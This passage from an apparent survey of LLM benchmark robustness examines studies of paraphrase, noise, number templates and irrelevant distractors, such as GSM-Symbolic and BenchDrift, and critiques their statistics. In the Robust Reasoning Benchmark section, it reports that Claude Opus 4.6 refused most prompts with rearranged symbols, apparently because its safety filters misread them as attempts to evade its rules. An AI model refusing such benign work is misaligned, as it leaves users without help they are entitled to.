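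Unreadable answers probably explain part of the results for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weaker models. When it received a few worked examples before each question, it scored 33.1% on the original items and 10.7% on items with quotation marks at each end. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so many of its outputs on the quoted items probably contained no valid choice.

A separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 excludes unreadable answers and weights every question equally, whereas the main results weight every benchmark equally. Across questions altered with typos, deleted small words or runs of spaces, Claude lost 2.79 points when it answered directly and 2.38 when it reasoned step by step first. In the main results, its average loss from the same three changes was 5.11 points. Because the weighting also differs, it is impossible to say how much of the gap comes from unreadable answers,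 but the size of the effect clearly depends on the scoring.

The effect also depends on how much noise the researchers add. The default setting puts the probability of a typo at 50% per word and 50% per character, which produces far more typos than people normally make. *Brittlebench* tested two models with increasing numbers of typos, and accuracy fell fairly steadily in both. Combining changes usually lowered accuracy further, and some pairs reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU accuracy by about 45 points.

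Word-level noise cut Qwen3-32B's score on a programming benchmark from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied stray spaces from the prompt into its code, writing "numbe r" for a variable, so the code would not run. This is a serious failure for anyone who needs working code, but it is weak evidence that the model misunderstood the task.

### BenchDrift's wider range of rewrites

BenchDrift, a method by Thakur and colleagues, creates variants of benchmark problems. A program first checks which changes suit each problem, since a name, for example, can be replaced only if the problem contains one. One language model then writes the variants, a second discards any that it classifies as having a different answer from the original, and a third marks the tested model's answers. Thakur and colleagues tested eight open models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, using 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard,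 a set of harder multi-step mathematics problems.

Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, scored 93.4% on the published version of GSM8K. It answered 38.2% of the problems correctly in every wording and 99.2% in at least one. Across all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the gap between worst-case and best-case accuracy averaged 74.7 percentage points. The paper gives two figures for the number of variants behind this gap: an average of 20.2 valid variants per problem where it describes the experiment, and roughly 13 where it analyzes how many are needed. It does not explain the difference.

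Adding whitespace made the models lose 11.7% of their correct answers, the smallest share for any of the 32 changes. The loss was 27.9% for retelling the problem as a narrative, 41.2% for the programming form, and 48.9%, the largest, for turning the problem into a series of smaller questions. The changes that did the most harm were mostly the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models.

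The programming form also recovered 21.6% of wrong answers, more than any other change. That makes sense because the rewrite can supply the formula while replacing a familiar story with something like code. This changes the task and makes some problems easier for some models.

In the published example of the most damaging change, a version of the bookshelf problem, Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. The printed part opens with the smaller questions and contains no measurements. The example is abridged, so the full variant may have included them, but if it didn't, Phi-4's reply was correct.

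Some of the original scores are odd too. Qwen3-8B scored 48.0% on GSM8K, while Qwen2.5-7B, an older and slightly smaller model from the same family, scored 87.6%. Qwen3-8B also failed the apples-and-oranges problem when the only real change was moving the sale to a farmers' market. A model that scores 72.0% on MMLU should be able to solve that problem, so a limit on answer length or a marking error may have caused some of its failures.

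Changing whitespace leaves the content intact, so the 11.7% loss it causes may be close to what almost any edit would cause for these models under this marking system. The losses near 40% or 50% from other changes are much larger. Thakur and colleagues also found that losses were lowest, at 19.6%, when the variant was about as long as the original, and rose to 34.7% when it was more than twice as long. This fits the idea that a long rewrite adds work, although length is only a rough measure of the added work.

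Models also lost some correct answers that they had originally given with high confidence. When the original answer had an average token probability of at least 95%, models still lost 18.5% of their correct answers on the variants, compared with 38.1% when the average was below 85%.

### Why paraphrase looks harmless in one study and damaging in the other

Model strength alone does not seem to explain why Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 0.38 points and Phi-4 lost 55. Claude is much stronger than any model in *BenchDrift*, but Llama 3.1 8B appears in both studies and shows the same contrast. Its accuracy rose slightly after every kind of paraphrase in *Brittlebench*, and it fell from 82.6% to 18.8% in the worst case on GSM8K in *BenchDrift*.

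The metrics explain much of the difference, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones in the mean drops that *Brittlebench* reports but not in BenchDrift's worst case. When Thakur and colleagues rewrote problems in mathematical symbols, one of their milder changes, models got 25.3% of their previously correct answers wrong and 20.1% of their previously wrong answers right. Average accuracy across their models and benchmarks was about 59%, so those rates would produce a mean drop of only about 7 points.

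Tran found a clearer case on ARC questions. Swapping easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", changed around fifty of each model's answers but barely changed its accuracy.

The number and kinds of variants also matter. BenchDrift's worst case combines many variants, including personas, pseudo-code and serial questions, while the paraphrase figures in *Brittlebench* come from three fairly ordinary rewrites, each scored separately. In BenchDrift's ranking, changes of wording and style tend to do less damage than personas and restructuring. Ordinary rewording is therefore among the milder changes in both studies, which differ mainly in what they count.

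Spacing changes were the mildest in BenchDrift, which adds or tidies whitespace, and the worst for Claude in *Brittlebench*, which scatters runs of up to ten spaces through the text. These are different edits, so the results may not conflict.

Response format probably explains a smaller part of the contrast. Multiple-choice options limit what a badly worded question could mean, and a model that misinterprets the question can still pick the right letter by luck. A GSM8K problem needs several lines of working, so a small change early on has more chances to affect the result. But Phi-4's score on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, also fell from 80.6% to 21.4% in the worst case, so format alone cannot explain the contrast.

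The mean drop in accuracy is the better guide to how rewording affects someone who asks a question once, in ordinary language. Worst-case accuracy is more relevant to a company that needs the same answer however its customers phrase a request, provided that the variants resemble real requests.

### Which model comes out ahead

*Brittlebench* ranked its six open-weight models on each benchmark, then again after each change. The order differed in 63% of cases. This figure counts any change in the order, including two neighbours with almost equal scores changing places. Tran incorrectly repeats it as the rate at which the ranking of two models reverses, which would be far more alarming. Six models make 15 pairs, and if each pair had an independent 6.4% chance of swapping, the order would change 63% of the time.

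The rank correlations suggest rather more movement than that. A correlation of 1 means the models stay in the same order, and swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six gives 0.94. After paraphrase, the average correlation was between 0.84 and 0.89, equivalent to two or three such swaps. Padding with line breaks lowered it to 0.63.

A much larger comparison found more stable rankings. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, and tested 34 models. They randomly chose one version of each question, repeated this 1,000 times, and ranked the models by their median accuracy. Kendall's tau between the new and original rankings was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so fewer than about 5% of pairs of models changed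 order.

The models' average accuracies ranged from 24% to 87%, so many pairs were too far apart to swap ranks. Taking the median over many mixtures of paraphrases also evens out the effect of any one wording. The two studies suggest that paraphrasing rarely overturns a clear lead but can easily reorder models with similar scores, and most published claims that a new model is the best rest on small leads.

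Paraphrasing the questions lowered most scores in Lunardi and colleagues' study. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did worse, five stayed about the same and one improved. Across the original wording and five paraphrases, the average model gave different answers to the same question 15% to 30% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

Some of this may have happened because the researchers instructed GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment naturally. Items in HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, consist of an unfinished passage and four possible continuations. If the paraphrase finishes the passage, perhaps none of the four will fit. The researchers planned to check the paraphrases manually in future work.

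### More right answers, more to lose

Thakur and colleagues conclude that the models that do best on a benchmark are those whose scores depend most on its wording, because losses minus gains rise almost linearly with a model's original accuracy (correlation 0.98).

Equally sensitive models would produce the same pattern. Suppose that rewording makes every model lose a share L of its right answers and recover a share G of its wrong ones. For a model with accuracy A, losses are LA and gains are G(1 − A), so the difference is

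LA − G(1 − A) = (L + G)A − G.

This is a straight line that rises with A, even though L and G are the same for every model. The score of a model that gets 95% of the problems right can fall a long way but can rise by at most 5 percentage points.

Dividing the losses by the number of right answers gives a different picture. These are the GSM8K results for four of the eight models:

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Loss in worst case, points | Share of right answers lost | Problems that flipped either way |
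|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8% | 56.8 | 60% | 61.0% |
| Phi-4 | 93.4% | 55.2 | 59% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.6% | 63.8 | 77% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.4% | 45.6 | 94% | 88.4% |

The stronger models lost a smaller share of their right answers and flipped on fewer problems. On MATH-Hard, Mistral-7B lost all of its right answers. These results contradict the claim that the best models depend most on wording. They do not prove that stronger models are less sensitive to wording itself, because a weak model's right answers include more lucky or borderline ones, which would be easy to lose for any reason.

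A narrower claim remains. A strong model's published score lies near the top of its range, so it gives little idea of how low the worst case might be.

Lunardi and colleagues measured how often each model gave the same answer to all six versions of a question. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent (a correlation of 0.79). This too is partly automatic, because a model that is nearly always right must give the same answer to nearly all versions of a question.

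Among smaller models, the correlation was −0.51. Six of them had almost identical scores, close to chance, on every benchmark, as would happen if they always chose the same option number.

### When the model has to decode the question first

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, applied 13 changes, all clearly different from ordinary rewording, to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The mildest puts "not not" in front of adjectives and numbers. Others reverse the letters in each word, mix the words of two problems together, or write the text back and forth across a grid. The prompt explains the rule for every change except "not not". A program can restore every original exactly, so these variants avoid the risk that paraphrasing changes the problem.

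Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, two open-weight reasoning models. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because the model refused most prompts with rearranged symbols. These refusals don't show whether it could solve the problems. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the prompts as attempts to get round its rules.

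The newest commercial models in these studies of rewording are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. *Brittlebench* is dated October 2026, but it uses the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The results for commercial models released in 2026 therefore cover only ciphers and strange layouts. A model that handles those might still be sensitive to an ordinary paraphrase.

Golikov and colleagues take the drops in open-weight models' scores as a sign that these models' reasoning is overfitted to standard text. The drops don't establish this, because a model has to decode each problem before solving it. A model that decodes half the problems correctly and solves 90% of those will score about 45%, even though its mathematical ability has not changed.

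Comparing two of the layouts suggests that decoding is a large part of the difficulty. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text snaked horizontally and 65% when it snaked vertically. Qwen3-30B scored 16% and about 1%, respectively. Both layouts contain the same problems, so the difference must come from decoding or its side effects. The horizontal layout leaves every other line readable from left to right, while the vertical one separates nearly all neighbouring letters.

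Reformatting the question also makes the answer longer. The researchers capped each output at about 32,000 tokens and counted any that reached the cap as wrong, so a model that uses thousands of tokens decoding the question has fewer left for the mathematics.

Decoding a question may also distract the model from solving it. In a second experiment, Golikov and colleagues gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and graded only the last answer. All the open-weight models did worse on the last problem after working through the others. If earlier work interferes with later reasoning, a long decoding stage could lower the score even when the model decodes the text perfectly.

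A researcher could separate decoding from reasoning by asking the model to write out the restored problem, checking it against the original, and calculating accuracy only for the problems the model restored correctly. Without that step, a high score such as GPT-5.4's is good evidence that a model can do both, but a low score could mean that it is bad at either.

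## Changing names, numbers and facts

Changing the numbers in a problem changes its answer, so a model has to work out the new answer instead of repeating a memorised one, which it could still do if the problem were only reworded. A program can fill in the numbers and calculate the answers, so researchers can make thousands of variants from a few problems. But new numbers can also make a problem harder, so a model may score lower on the variants even if it hadn't memorised the original answers.

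### How a template works

Here is an invented item: "Maya splits 24 pupils into 4 equal teams, and then 2 pupils leave each team. How many pupils are left in each team?" The answer is 4. A researcher can turn it into a *template* in four steps:

1. Mark the parts that may change: "NAME splits N pupils into K equal teams, and then M pupils leave each team."
2. Write the answer as a formula, N ÷ K − M.
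3. Choose a list of names, a range for each number, and any constraints that the numbers must meet together.
4. Run a program that draws names and numbers at random, rejects any draw that breaks a constraint, fills in the text and calculates the answer.

Suppose N can be anything from 20 to 30, K from 3 to 6 and M either 2 or 3, with no other constraints. The program might draw 25 pupils and 4 teams, which puts 6.25 pupils in each team. Of the 44 possible pairs of N and K, 32 give a team size that isn't a whole number. Requiring K to divide N exactly prevents this but leaves only 24 sets of numbers, including the original, which is too few for 50 different variants.

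The obvious remedy is to widen the ranges, say to 400 pupils and 20 teams. The program might then draw 391 pupils and 17 teams, which gives 23 pupils in each team and 21 after two leave. The steps are the same, but dividing 391 by 17 is much harder than dividing 24 by 4.

A carelessly chosen range of values can also leave a problem without an answer. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an earlier set of template variants, in which Andre catches six cod and sells them by weight, but the problem gives the weights of only the first, second and last fish. The template evidently let the number of fish vary but always listed three weights.

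That earlier set comes from *GSM-Symbolic* by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), who did check their templates. They confirmed that each template gave the original answer when filled with the original numbers, and they read ten random variants of each. After testing the models, they reviewed any variant that fewer than two models had answered correctly. The cod problem could easily pass that last check. If the program calculated the answer key from the three listed weights, a model that added them up would match it.

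### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues made templates from 100 of GSM8K's test questions and generated 50 variants of each, changing both names and numbers. They divided the 5,000 variants into 50 sets, each with one variant of every question, so that each set's score could be compared with the score on the 100 originals. They tested 25 models, using prompts that contained eight worked examples and an instruction to think step by step.

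Most models did worse on the variants. Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google, scored 87.0% on the originals and averaged 79.1% on the variants. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0% to 82.1%. The strongest models' scores changed less. GPT-4o went from 95.0% to 94.9%, o1-preview fell from 96.0% to 92.7%, and o1-mini rose from 93.0% to 94.5%. Changing only the numbers lowered scores more than changing only the names, which left them fairly close to the originals.

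Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the test questions had leaked into the models' training data. They also proposed the much broader hypothesis that current language models cannot reason logically and instead reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

Part of their case was that a model's score varied between sets of variants, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B. Some variation is inevitable with only 100 questions in a set. If a model had an independent 79% chance of solving each question, its scores would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, and Gemma2-9B's was 3.0. The model gave its most probable answer each time, so its scores varied only because it solved some versions of a question and failed others. That doesn't show that it did better on the originals because it had seen them.

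The researchers also made harder templates by adding one or two conditions that affect the answer, such as a further cut in the price of a phone call after 25 minutes. The accuracy of the instruction-tuned Gemma2-9B fell from 79.1% to 68.1% with one added condition and 41.8% with two. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the steepness of such falls as a sign of pattern matching. The steepness is hard to interpret, though, because any solver that sometimes makes mistakes will do worse on longer problems and, as they acknowledge, an added condition does not always add exactly one step. o1-preview did no worse with added conditions than without them, scoring 95.4% with one and 94.0% with two.

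### The re-evaluation of GSM-Symbolic

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran the main set again on 20 of the open models. Some of their scores were very different from the published ones:

| Model | 2024 study, originals → variants | 2026 re-evaluation, originals → variants |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 50.0 → 25.6 | 48.0 → 47.7 |
| Gemma2-9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 → 79.1 | 86.0 → 82.6 |
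| Phi-2 | 53.0 → 41.4 | 60.0 → 39.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 → 82.1 | 87.0 → 79.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 61.0 → 74.6 | 55.0 → 47.4 |

Długosz and colleagues suggest that changes in the downloadable models or small details of the prompt caused the differences. For Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B, a copying error looks more likely. In the 2024 results, the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models have the same average and standard deviation on the variants, to the last decimal place. Someone probably entered one version's results for both. If so, the 2024 study's largest drop on the main set of variants (24.4 points, for Gemma-7B) and its only large rise there (13.6 points, for Llama3-8B) are mistakes.

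The two groups also tested significance differently. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the 50 set scores with the score on the original questions, using a test that treats the original score as exact. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the set scores' average has a standard error of only 0.4, so a drop of 1 point would count as significant. But the original score is far less certain than that average because it comes from 100 questions in one wording each.

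Długosz and colleagues calculated p-values using a mixed model and resampling whole templates. In this analysis, the scores of 8 of the 20 models changed significantly. With 20 tests at the 5% level, about one false positive is expected even if no score has really changed. After a correction for this, only Phi-2's drop of 20 points remained significant.

This is weaker evidence against a drop than it may seem. Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and the average change was a loss of 5.3 points. Llama3-8B-Instruct lost 7.1 points, but that loss was not significant at the 5% level because 100 original questions are too few to measure a loss of that size reliably. But the 19 drops are not independent evidence, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those are easier than their variants, every model will tend to do worse on the variants.

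The originals do seem to be easier in one respect, because their numbers are smaller. Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in the two sets of questions and found that those in the variants clearly tend to be larger. The share of numbers below a given size differs between the two sets by up to 12 percentage points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues noticed that the variants had more three-digit answers, but judged that this did not matter because models are accurate at arithmetic of that size. When they checked the calculations that the instruction-tuned Gemma2-9B wrote out, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. But if a problem takes four calculations and any mistake ruins the answer, those rates would produce a gap of about 2.3 points in the final score. That is a sizeable part of a typical drop, though it does not explain all of the 7.9 points they reported for this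 model.

To control for number size, Długosz and colleagues summed the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in each question. Maya's original problem would score log 24 + log 4 + log 2, or about 2.3, and the version with 391 pupils and 17 teams would score about 4.1. When they added this measure to the mixed model, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant for four of the eight language models that had shown a significant change.

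An effect can lose significance without disappearing. Six of the eight p-values were originally between 0.02 and 0.05, so a slightly smaller estimate or a slightly wider interval would have been enough to make those results non-significant. The measure is also crude, because a problem with 400 pupils in 20 teams scores higher than one with 391 pupils in 17 teams, even though dividing 400 by 20 is far easier than dividing 391 by 17.

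In a more direct test, each model wrote a short Python program and the computer did the arithmetic. Phi-2 then scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants, or 66.0% and 63.8% with a more structured prompt. Neither difference was significant. Phi-2 could evidently set up the new problems about as well as the old ones, so its large drop in the main test probably came from calculation errors. The drop therefore suggests a real weakness in arithmetic, but it is poor evidence that the model was reciting solutions.

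Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned in training for the drops in Gemma2-9B (the basic version) and Mathstral-7B. Their reasons were that number size had little effect on either model and that the drops were significant only with the original prompt. Here too, the significance threshold exaggerates the contrast between prompts. Gemma2-9B lost 7.9 points with the original prompt, a significant drop, and 5.5 with a simple rewording of the prompt's worked examples, which was not significant.

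Mirzadeh and colleagues had already responded to an earlier critique of their statistics, by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025). In an updated version of their paper, they accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but say that extensive testing would add little to the paper's main point. They object to treating each answer as a weighted coin toss. A pupil may score 50% on a test, without any element of chance, by answering all the primary-school questions and none of the secondary-school ones. Similarly, they argue, a model that really understood a question would solve it under any name, and one that didn't would always fail. Gemma2-9B solved some questions only under certain names. Mirzadeh and colleagues leave readers to decide which assumptions are better.

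This is a reasonable defence of the claim that the models are inconsistent, which doesn't depend on a drop in the average score. It doesn't support the claim that the models did better on the published questions because they had seen them. For that, the models would have to score reliably higher on the originals than on comparable variants.

All 20 models in the re-evaluation have 27 billion parameters or fewer, and Długosz and colleagues tested no proprietary or more recent models. They also left out the harder templates and the set with irrelevant clauses, where the 2024 study found its largest drops, so their criticism doesn't apply directly to those results.

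### Keeping the numbers and changing the story

Singh and colleagues avoided the problem of larger numbers by changing a story's events while aiming to keep its calculation and answer the same. A problem about a plague infecting people might become one about a spreading rumour. They used the same 100 GSM8K questions as Mirzadeh and colleagues.

Language models wrote the variants in two ways. Some started from the worked solution and invented a question to fit it, which allows large changes to the story. Others started from the original question and changed the facts but, as instructed, kept the numbers. A program rejected variants whose numbers didn't match, and GPT-4o judged whether the old answer still fitted. The researchers also removed variants that were too similar to the original or to one another.

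A final, optional filter used answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. If all three models solved a variant, the filter kept it only if its word overlap with the original fell within a chosen range. At the strictest setting, the filter removed every variant that all three had solved.

Singh and colleagues then tested 12 other models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, which makes 14 sets of results. These are the average losses compared with GSM8K:

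| Test | Variants | Average loss, points |
|---|---|---|
| New story, no filter | 685 | 2.29 |
| New story, medium filter | 300 | 4.02 |
| New story, strictest filter | 111 | 12.00 |

The paper's main results use the medium filter, under which all 14 losses were statistically significant. But the filter selects for difficulty. Models tend to fail on the same variants, so removing those that three models solved would lower the average score even if changing the story had no effect. The unfiltered figure is a better estimate of the effect of changing the story, and it is about the same as the 2.36 points that these models lost on GSM-Symbolic. Without the filter, 11 of the 14 losses were significant. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort lost 1.42 points, which could easily be chance.

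The average loss rose to 8.28 points with the medium filter when the method was applied to GSM-Symbolic's variants, so that the story changed as well as the names and numbers. That figure has the same selection problem, and it includes the effect of any faults in the templates.

Human reviewers checked that every variant kept the key numbers and the old answer, and that its story made sense and was solvable. Singh and colleagues discarded the variants that failed. They report two reviewers per variant and fewer than 3% rejected in the main text, but three reviewers and about 4% rejected in the appendix. The rejection rate was low either way, and reading every variant is a much stronger check than reading a sample.

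The reviewers' criteria did not cover difficulty, and some variants need more work than others. In one, a shopper with $1,100 spends all but $11. Another version of the same problem has the same answer but gives the amount left as 1% of her money, so the model must first work out the $11. Other variants are clearer than the original. One states that a month has four weeks, which the GSM8K question leaves the reader to guess, and models did better on it. The average loss of 2.29 points therefore combines the effect of an unfamiliar story with small changes in difficulty in both directions.

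These results also update GSM-Symbolic for newer models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The losses on GSM-Symbolic were mostly small, but GPT-5.1 lost 5.20 points at medium reasoning effort and only 2.15 at minimal effort. It would be odd for extra reasoning to make grade-school arithmetic worse. A model that reasons for longer may be more likely to notice that a question such as the cod problem has no answer, and the scoring would then count its reply as wrong. Nobody has checked this, so it would be worth reading those replies before treating the loss as a failure of reasoning. None of the studies in this section includes a model released in 2026.

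### Names and number formats

The smallest changes of this kind leave even the answer alone. *Fragile Reasoning* tested three open models on its 677 GSM8K pairs, 341 with new names and 336 with a new number format. It counts a flip when a model solves the original and fails the variant. These are the flips as a share of all pairs:

| Model | New names | New number format |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% |
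| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% |

The rates for number formats are surprisingly high. They count only problems that a model solved before the change and failed after it, but gains on other problems could not have offset these losses. Qwen2.5-7B solved 87.6% of the GSM8K problems in Thakur and colleagues' experiment. If it did about as well on the originals here, it failed only about 12% of them and could gain no more than that, so its accuracy must have fallen by at least 27 points when "$5" became "5 dollars". Mistral-7B lost 63.1% of the problems, so it must have solved at least that share of the originals. Yet Długosz and colleagues, using a different sample of GSM8K, measured accuracies of 36% and 52% for the versions released before and after it.

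A scoring fault would explain this better than a failure of arithmetic. The models were prompted to write the answer after a marker. If "5 dollars" in the question leads a model to end with "18 dollars" instead of "$18", a strict scoring program might fail to read a correct answer. This is only a guess, but comparing the saved answers would quickly confirm or rule it out.

The results for names are more plausible. They seem higher than GSM-Symbolic's small effect of names would suggest, but that effect was a change in average accuracy, where gains offset losses.

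*Fragile Reasoning* also used *activation patching*, which replaces part of a model's internal state on the variant with the corresponding state from the original. Patching at the changed words restored the right answer in 43 of 60 failures for Llama-3-8B, but in only 3 of 60 for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B. Similar failures may therefore have different causes in different models. The test can't show whether a model solved the original by remembering it, because the patch restores part of the model's response to the original whether or not it was memorized.

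### Small edits that change the method

Changing the names and numbers in a problem doesn't change the method needed to solve it. A model that has learned a procedure for one type of problem can therefore do well on every variant from a template without knowing when the procedure applies. Detecting this weakness requires an edit that looks small but calls for a different method. MATH-Perturb, a 2025 benchmark by Huang and colleagues, is built around such edits.

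An invented example shows how they work:

| Find the smallest value of | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| x + 9/x, where x is greater than 0 | Make the two parts equal | 6 |
| x + 16/x, where x is greater than 0 | Make the two parts equal | 8 |
| x + 9/x, where x is at least 4 | Use the smallest x allowed | 6.25 |

In the first problem, x and 9/x always multiply to 9. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so x is 3 and the answer is 6. Changing 9 to 16 gives a new answer by the same method. In the last problem, x can't be 3. The sum grows as x rises above 3, so the smallest value is 6.25, at x = 4.

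A model that has memorised only the answer to the first problem may output 6 every time. One that has memorised the method will output 6, 8 and 6, which is right when only the numbers change but wrong when the method no longer applies. The last edit resembles those in a contrast set, but it also makes the familiar solution invalid.

The old method gives a specific wrong answer, which helps identify why a model failed. A model that answers 6 to the last problem has probably used that method, while one that answers 6.5 may have chosen the right method and miscalculated. However, a model could also answer 6 because it overlooked the condition on x. A newly written story that needs the same reasoning is a useful control, for example one about a rectangular pen with an area of 9 square metres and one side at least 4 metres long. If the model accounts for the minimum length in the story but not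 in the familiar equation, memory of the familiar solution is the better explanation.

Edits that change the solution method are more likely to change a problem's difficulty than edits that only change its numbers. The new method may be less common or need more steps, and a person who knows the first method well may not know the second. Unless researchers also examine the wrong answers or use a control, a drop in accuracy on these edits could just mean that the new problems are harder.

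### Separating memory from difficulty

The simplest precaution is to make the variants as easy as the originals. Template authors can require the same number of digits in the question, each intermediate result and the answer. The variants may still be harder, because people who write problems by hand tend to choose convenient numbers. A random draw may replace 12 × 25 with 13 × 27, which has just as many digits but is harder to work out. Letting the model use a calculator or write a program, as Długosz and colleagues did, removes most of the remaining difference in arithmetic but changes the form of the task.

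Another approach is to check whether models give the original answer to a changed problem. Singh and colleagues rejected a faulty variant of a problem about mixing two fruit drinks, in which the rewrite had changed the share of water in the peach drink from four-sixths to 60%. The original answer is 14 litres, but the new share gives 13.4 litres if the spill happens before the mixing, as in the original. They report that models sometimes still reached the original answer on faulty variants like this one, and suggest that memorisation is the reason. This is better evidence of memorisation than a lower score, since greater difficulty would not lead a model to one particular wrong number. The check can detect only some cases, however, because a model may have memorised the steps of a solution and apply them to the new numbers.

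Singh and colleagues also compared benchmarks of different ages. Changing the story lowered models' scores by about 5% on a set of problems from 2022, barely lowered them on a logic benchmark from 2024, and did not lower them on a benchmark from late 2025. They suggest that models have memorised more of the older material. That fits the results, but the benchmarks also test quite different skills, and three are too few to separate the effect of age from that of other differences.

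The most convincing design applies the same templates to published problems and to new ones that no model has seen. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 82% when the numbers change in published problems, and from 85% to 80% when they change in new problems of the same kind. Memorization cannot explain the 5-point loss on the new problems, so that loss must come from harder numbers or sensitivity to the change. The additional 3-point loss on the published problems is an estimate of the effect of having seen them. With 100 problems in each group, the margin of error would be much larger than 3 points, so this design needs many more problems than GSM-Symbolic used.

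It also needs new problems that match the old ones in style and difficulty. GSM1K imitates GSM8K for this purpose, but Mirzadeh and colleagues note that it is not publicly available. Keeping it private stops models from training on it, but also stops other researchers from making templates from it.

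## Adding irrelevant information

Adding irrelevant information to a word problem leaves the original sentences, calculation and answer unchanged, so it doesn't make the arithmetic harder, as changing the numbers can. But the model has to choose the relevant facts before using them. Most school problems don't require this because they usually contain only the facts needed for the solution, so a solver can often succeed with the shortcut of using every number in the story.

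### Kinds of distractor

Another invented item is "A baker makes 5 trays of 12 rolls and sells 40 rolls. How many rolls does she have left?" The answer is 20 and stays 20 after each of these additions.

| Property | Added text | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Different topic | "The baker's cousin plays the violin." | Easy to dismiss, since it shares little with the problem |
| Same topic | "The rolls contain rye flour." | The topic alone no longer shows that the sentence is irrelevant |
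| Contains a number | "The oven is 15 years old." | Using every number gives a wrong answer |
| Position | The oven sentence, placed first or just before the question | A late sentence may interrupt the calculation |
| Length | A paragraph about the shop, its street and its customers | The facts that matter are further apart |
| Suggests an operation | "Six of the remaining rolls are slightly burnt." | Subtracting 6 gives 14 |

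A distractor can have several of these properties at once. The sentence about burnt rolls is on topic, contains a number and suggests subtraction, so a wrong answer doesn't show which property caused it. To find out, researchers have to vary one property at a time and write the distractors without consulting the tested model's answers. Adversarial SQuAD and CatAttack instead search for text that makes a model fail.

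### GSM-IC

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen et al., 2023) added one sentence to each of 100 GSM8K problems, just before the question. The sentences came from templates and varied in topic, in whether they mentioned someone connected to a character in the problem, and in whether their number was similar in size to those in the problem. The resulting dataset, GSM-IC, contains 58,052 variants.

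They tested two OpenAI models from 2022 on a sample of 4,000 variants. With step-by-step reasoning, code-davinci-002 solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the variants. The topic of the added sentence mattered most. The model solved 63.1% of variants when the sentence was on-topic and 80.7% when it was off-topic. Accuracy was also lower when the sentence mentioned a character connected to one in the problem (68.3% against 76.6%), while the size of the number in the sentence made less difference (70.2% against 74.6%).

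The comparison between on-topic and off-topic sentences is more reliable than the overall drop in accuracy. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. The model solved about 60% of the larger set these problems came from, so the selection inflated its score on the originals, and almost any edit would have turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. But Shi and colleagues added both kinds of sentence to largely the same problems, so selection can't explain the 17.6-point difference between them.

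A distractor can also cause an error without entering the calculation. In one problem, Maria buys soap at $8 a bar and each bar lasts two months, so she spends $48 a year. When the problem included an extra sentence about her neighbour buying shampoo every ten months, the model did not use the ten months, but it also did not account for each bar lasting two months. It multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96.

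When the most common of 20 sampled answers to each problem was used, accuracy was 96.0% on the originals and 88.1% on the variants, a loss of 7.9 points instead of 22.6. The model could therefore often solve a problem with the distractor present, even when its most probable line of reasoning was wrong.

The model solved only 6% of problems regardless of which sentence was added when it gave one answer, and 30% when it took a majority vote of several answers. Each problem had about 40 variants in the sample, so even a fairly reliable model would have low worst-case scores.

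### GSM-NoOp

Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-NoOp, short for "no operation", by adding distractors to their GSM-Symbolic templates. The distractors suggest an operation that the problem doesn't require. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

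All the models did much worse than on the variants without the extra clause. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and Phi-3-mini from 80.7% to 18.0%. The paper's often-repeated drop of "up to 65%" is in percentage points. It compares GSM-NoOp with the full GSM8K test set, so it includes any effect of the new names and numbers.

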